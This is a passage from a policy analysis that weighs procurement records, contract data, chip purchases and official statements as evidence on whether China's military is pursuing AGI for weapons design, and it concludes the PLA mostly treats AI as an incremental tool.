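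The budgets were mostly small, and many units wanted delivery within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA was buying prototypes to see what worked. They found no request for a major weapons system, and they describe none for AGI. The closest request was to coordinate "general and domain-specific intelligent models" that handle video, speech, text and code, where "general" means general-purpose.

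The study is much weaker evidence about weapons design. Its researchers left out most requests for robots, semiconductors and AI for engineering, which they plan to cover in later reports. They also read only part of the collection by hand and did not count requests by type, so a request for AI-led design could be among the 9,000 without appearing in the study.

Two requests from 2025 come closer to matching the writings. In an April 2026 article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick report that a PLA research laboratory asked in May 2025 for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Such modelling can predict how an aircraft appears to radar and heat sensors, which helps in designing stealthy aircraft and in recognising other countries' aircraft. In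 July another buyer wanted a server to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which McFaul and Bresnick think could be used to model weapons, among many other things.

These requests show that PLA laboratories want to use language models alongside their engineering work, but not that an AI would choose what to design. The sixteen chips would fit in only two servers. Neither request resembles the strong evidence invented for the worked example on probability, which was an order for a system that designs weapons with AGI.

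### Who won the contracts

To track what the PLA bought rather than only what it requested, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from the same two years, won by 1,560 organisations. The 2,090 notices that gave a value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The total is roughly a thousandth of China's military spending over the period.

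State arms companies did best. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, where Wang Li wrote about intelligentization in 2017, won 90 contracts, and state-owned companies' contracts averaged about $747,000. Companies that declare no state ownership won more contracts than state-owned ones, at least among organisations that won two or more, but theirs averaged only $170,000. The most successful of them, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for speech translation and one for a decision-support system.

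McFaul and colleagues compared May to December in both years and found that the number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249 and their value by an eighth. This is steady growth. A crash programme would look more like a jump, if it appeared in public notices at all.

Some contract titles hide what the PLA was buying. Notices often use 某 ("a certain") in place of a name. For example, Northwestern Polytechnical University won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". The algorithm could be for a missile or for sorting spare parts. The title would fit almost any project, so an analyst who expects to find a secret AGI programme could read one into it.

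### Chips, clusters and rented computers

One computer purchase is a more serious candidate for spending that matches the writings. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announces a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records from 2019 to 2025. In the largest contract, the National University of Defense Technology agreed to pay about 396 million yuan ($55 million) for a cluster of 474 linked computers, or nodes. That is a tenth of the total value of CSET's priced contracts.

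WireScreen, an American corporate intelligence company, does not say in its announcement how many chips the university's cluster has. If each node held eight AI chips, a common arrangement, the cluster would have about 3,800. According to Tom's Hardware, a spokesperson for Nvidia, which wants to keep selling to China, responded to the findings by saying that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips. The cluster would have about 4 percent of that minimum.

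The comparison is a little too reassuring, because DeepSeek used only 2,048 Nvidia chips to train V3, the December 2024 model on which it built R1. A few thousand good chips can therefore produce a capable language model, though probably not one that matches the leaders of late 2026. The university has run supercomputers for scientific work for many years, so a purchase of this size would be expected whether or not anybody there was working on AGI.

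Other buyers had narrower aims. A unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force required its servers to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. The PLA's joint logistics force signed a 20-million-yuan agreement to rent time on AI chips from a commercial supplier. Renting can make a military programme harder to detect, because the chips stay in an ordinary civilian data centre and the military only sends its work there.

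### How the PLA uses DeepSeek and other commercial models

The PLA can also avoid the cost of training its own model. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies release open-weight models, meaning they publish the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own computers and train it further on their own data. The company need not know who is using the model and cannot switch it off.

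PLA units began asking for such models before DeepSeek became famous. In October 2024 one unit wanted models from the company Zhipu that staff could adapt on a military office network, according to *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026), a news agency report on an investigation by two US House committees. In August 2025 another unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents, compare images and analyse flight paths. McFaul and Bresnick also found a request for DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system.

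The most aggressive request came from a unit in Anhui province, which wanted DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber range, a closed network for practising attack and defence. McFaul and Bresnick date the notice to March 2025. The House committees quote the same two phrases from a notice of 10 July, which may be a later attempt to buy the same thing. The committees identified no real operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

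Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that PLA researchers have also used models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. In this method, called distillation, one model learns from the answers of another. It lets a laboratory with few chips obtain some of the abilities of a model that cost far more to train. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee argue that much of China's apparent progress in AI comes from distillation, but their chairmen are campaigning for an American alternative to Chinese models and have a reason to play that progress down.

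In *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul sum up the purchasing record with the sentence "China is not waiting for AI breakthroughs." They think the PLA is trying whatever is available and expects many small improvements to add up. This approach fits the view of AI as a tool much better than it fits Rong and Hu's.

But an army that did expect a Chinese company to build AGI might buy much the same things. It would want officers used to working with models, and isolated networks with servers that could run them. A server that runs DeepSeek today can run a stronger successor if the successor fits in its memory. The PLA is therefore becoming readier for AGI, whether or not anyone in the CMC intends this.

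### The 2026 defence budget and a commissar's article

The leadership has a more direct hand in budgets than in purchase orders. On 10 March 2026 Zhang Xiaogang, spokesperson for the armed forces' delegation to China's national legislature, explained what the year's increase in military spending was for. According to *Global Times*, this was the first such statement to name intelligentization as a priority alongside mechanization and informatization. Xi had endorsed intelligentization more than eight years earlier.

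Zhang listed four uses for the money. The PLA would develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. It would improve joint operations and build new kinds of forces on a larger scale. It would speed up work on advanced weapons, defence research and logistics. The rest would go to political discipline, training, personnel and military colleges. The newspaper gives no separate sum for any of these, so nobody can work out from the statement how much China spends on military AI.

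The statement is good evidence that the PLA now justifies its budget partly by citing intelligentization, but it provides almost no evidence about AGI. Zhang listed weapons research separately from intelligentization and did not connect the two. The wording on the three stages follows a party proposal of October 2025, so it was already settled when Zhang used it. Zhang Junshe, a military commentator whom the newspaper interviewed, said that intelligentization had only just started. Wu Zhizhong of the Academy of Military Sciences had written the same in November 2020, which suggests either that progress has been slow or that commentators like to repeat the phrase.

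Two months later Zhang Zhan, the political commissar of the National University of Defense Technology, wrote in the party newspaper *Study Times* that China must "fundamentally reverse dependence on others" in core technologies. A political commissar is the officer responsible for the party's authority in a military unit, and Zhang helps run the university, so his words carry more weight than a professor's. According to *Military official emphasizes innovation, self-reliance* (Jiang, 2026), Zhang wanted China to concentrate resources on frontier fields and give companies more influence over major decisions about military research.

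AI is one item in his list, next to quantum information, aerospace and exploration of the deep earth and deep sea. Jiang's account does not mention AGI. The call to end dependence could apply equally to machine tools or jet engines, so it does not show that China wants its own AGI. It also fits the university's own situation. The United States has restricted the university's access to American technology since 2015, yet WireScreen's study includes it among the institutions buying chips that are under American export controls.

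### Military ties of China's AGI institutes

No known institute under the CMC has AGI as its assigned task. The institutes that work on it are civilian, and CSET groups the largest state-funded ones into two blocs. One is centred on the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other links Peking and Tsinghua universities with Zhu Songchun's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

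The Institute of Automation has military ties. It helped develop Zidong Taichu, a large model that its makers describe as a route to AGI, and won five of the PLA contracts in CSET's collection. One was for processing audio and another was for recognising magnetic anomalies, small disturbances that can reveal a submarine. McFaul and colleagues add that the institute holds patents on drone groups and air combat algorithms.

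None of this work needs AGI, and the sums are modest. The whole Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts worth $19.8 million in two years. But people at the institute know how to bid for PLA work and what its officers want, so if Zidong Taichu's successors became much more capable, the PLA could easily find someone to adapt them.

Zhu and colleagues in Wuhan are instead building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of artificial people in which officials could test policies and watch for trouble. CSET presents this as a way to run cities and control their residents, and as a step towards AGI. Wuhan's supercomputing centre serves national defence, along with aerospace and genetics, but it is separate from the AI computing centre next door that hosts Zidong Taichu.

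Military funding alone does not show that an army is developing AGI weapons. Zhu and Wu Zhiqiang, the director of the Wuhan institute, both received numerous grants from US defence agencies when they worked at American universities, and nobody would conclude from this that the Pentagon was then running an AGI weapons programme. Armies fund research in computer vision and signal processing because they use cameras and radios.

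The most suggestive contact is with Zhipu, whose chief executive is among those who say openly that their company exists to pursue AGI. According to the House committees' investigation, people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but IANS notes that they did not say what the visitors discussed. Because a cyber unit has an obvious interest in software that writes and breaks code, the visits are better evidence of interest in hacking than in weapons design.

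### How far Chinese AI trails, and what the gap means

Chinese laboratories have less computing power than American ones. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission calls the gap significant in the annual report it sent to Congress in 2026, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). It attributes the gap mainly to American export controls, and finds that Huawei and Cambricon, the main Chinese designers of AI chips, still lag behind Nvidia. The same commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024.

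Chinese companies have partly made up for the shortage with foreign chips. Billman, writing in The Wire China in June 2026, cites a CNAS estimate that smugglers brought around 140,000 American chips into China in 2024. Billman also cites Epoch AI research that found developers used Western hardware for more than 90 percent of 130 language models released in China from 2017 to 2024. Other companies have rented Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia, a practice that the US government moved to block in November 2026.

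China is closer to the United States in AI models than in computing hardware. The Pentagon reported that the gap in language models narrowed during 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2025). By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best publicly released American ones, and the leading American laboratories had better models they had not released. CNAS (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers whose systems are good enough to pose serious problems for American security.

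A delay of several months may not matter much for weapons development. An army that takes several years to develop a missile loses little if its engineers get a better AI assistant half a year after their rivals do. The delay would matter more if AGI could quickly improve itself.

Governments often want things they lack the means to make, so China could be serious about AGI despite the computing gap. It decided to build an atomic bomb in 1955, when it had almost no nuclear industry, and tested one in 1964. The PLA's demand for Nvidia chips does not show that it wants AGI, because it also needs them to track ships and crack passwords.

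The gap affects how a PLA programme would probably work. As far as McFaul and Bresnick can tell, the most capable Chinese models come from commercial laboratories, not the government. Advanced chips are scarce, so an army that took tens of thousands of them for its own project would be taking them from the companies most likely to succeed. A PLA that wanted AGI would do better to leave the chips with the companies and ask for the result, but a PLA with no interest in AGI would leave them there too. The lack of a giant military data centre is therefore only weak evidence against an interest in AGI, though it is fairly strong evidence that the PLA is not trying to build AGI alone.

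### What secrecy hides and what it can't easily hide

Neither of CSET's collections includes classified documents, and the requests the researchers studied are no longer available online. An institute inside a state arms company could design weapons with AI under a secret order without buying anything on the open market or publishing anything. American officials may know more than the public, since the House committees' report has a classified annex.

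Still, the PLA's secrecy is uneven. It openly requested software to track satellites, attack networks and make fake videos, subjects on which Chinese officials are normally silent. It did so because it needed commercial suppliers to read the requests. If the PLA depended on such suppliers for an AGI programme, it would face the same pressure to tell at least some of them what it wanted.

The journals are harder to interpret. PLA authors have written little about AGI since Rong and Hu's article, but they hadn't written much before it either. When American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission, the gap was obvious because they had been publishing steadily. A few missing articles on AGI would be hard to notice. If the Institute of Automation or Zhu's group, which both publish constantly, went silent, that would be easier to notice and much more worrying.

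The researchers who train leading models are also difficult to hide, because they know one another well, sign papers and speak at conferences. If a dozen of them left DeepSeek or Alibaba for unnamed employers, their colleagues would notice within months. Neither CSET nor WireScreen studied hiring, so their records can't show whether anything like this has happened.

An advanced AI chip uses about a kilowatt or more of electricity once its share of the cooling is included, so 100,000 of them would need over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellite images can show the power lines and cooling equipment of such a site during construction, but not who is using the computers inside. The PLA could rent part of a commercial data centre, as its logistics force already does, and look like any other customer.

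A small team using a borrowed model would leave the fewest traces. But if the team succeeded, its designs would still have to go through wind tunnels, firing ranges and factories. Foreign governments already watch those places and would notice an unexplained rise in the number of new prototypes. They would then have to work out whether the cause was AI or more test sites and engineers.
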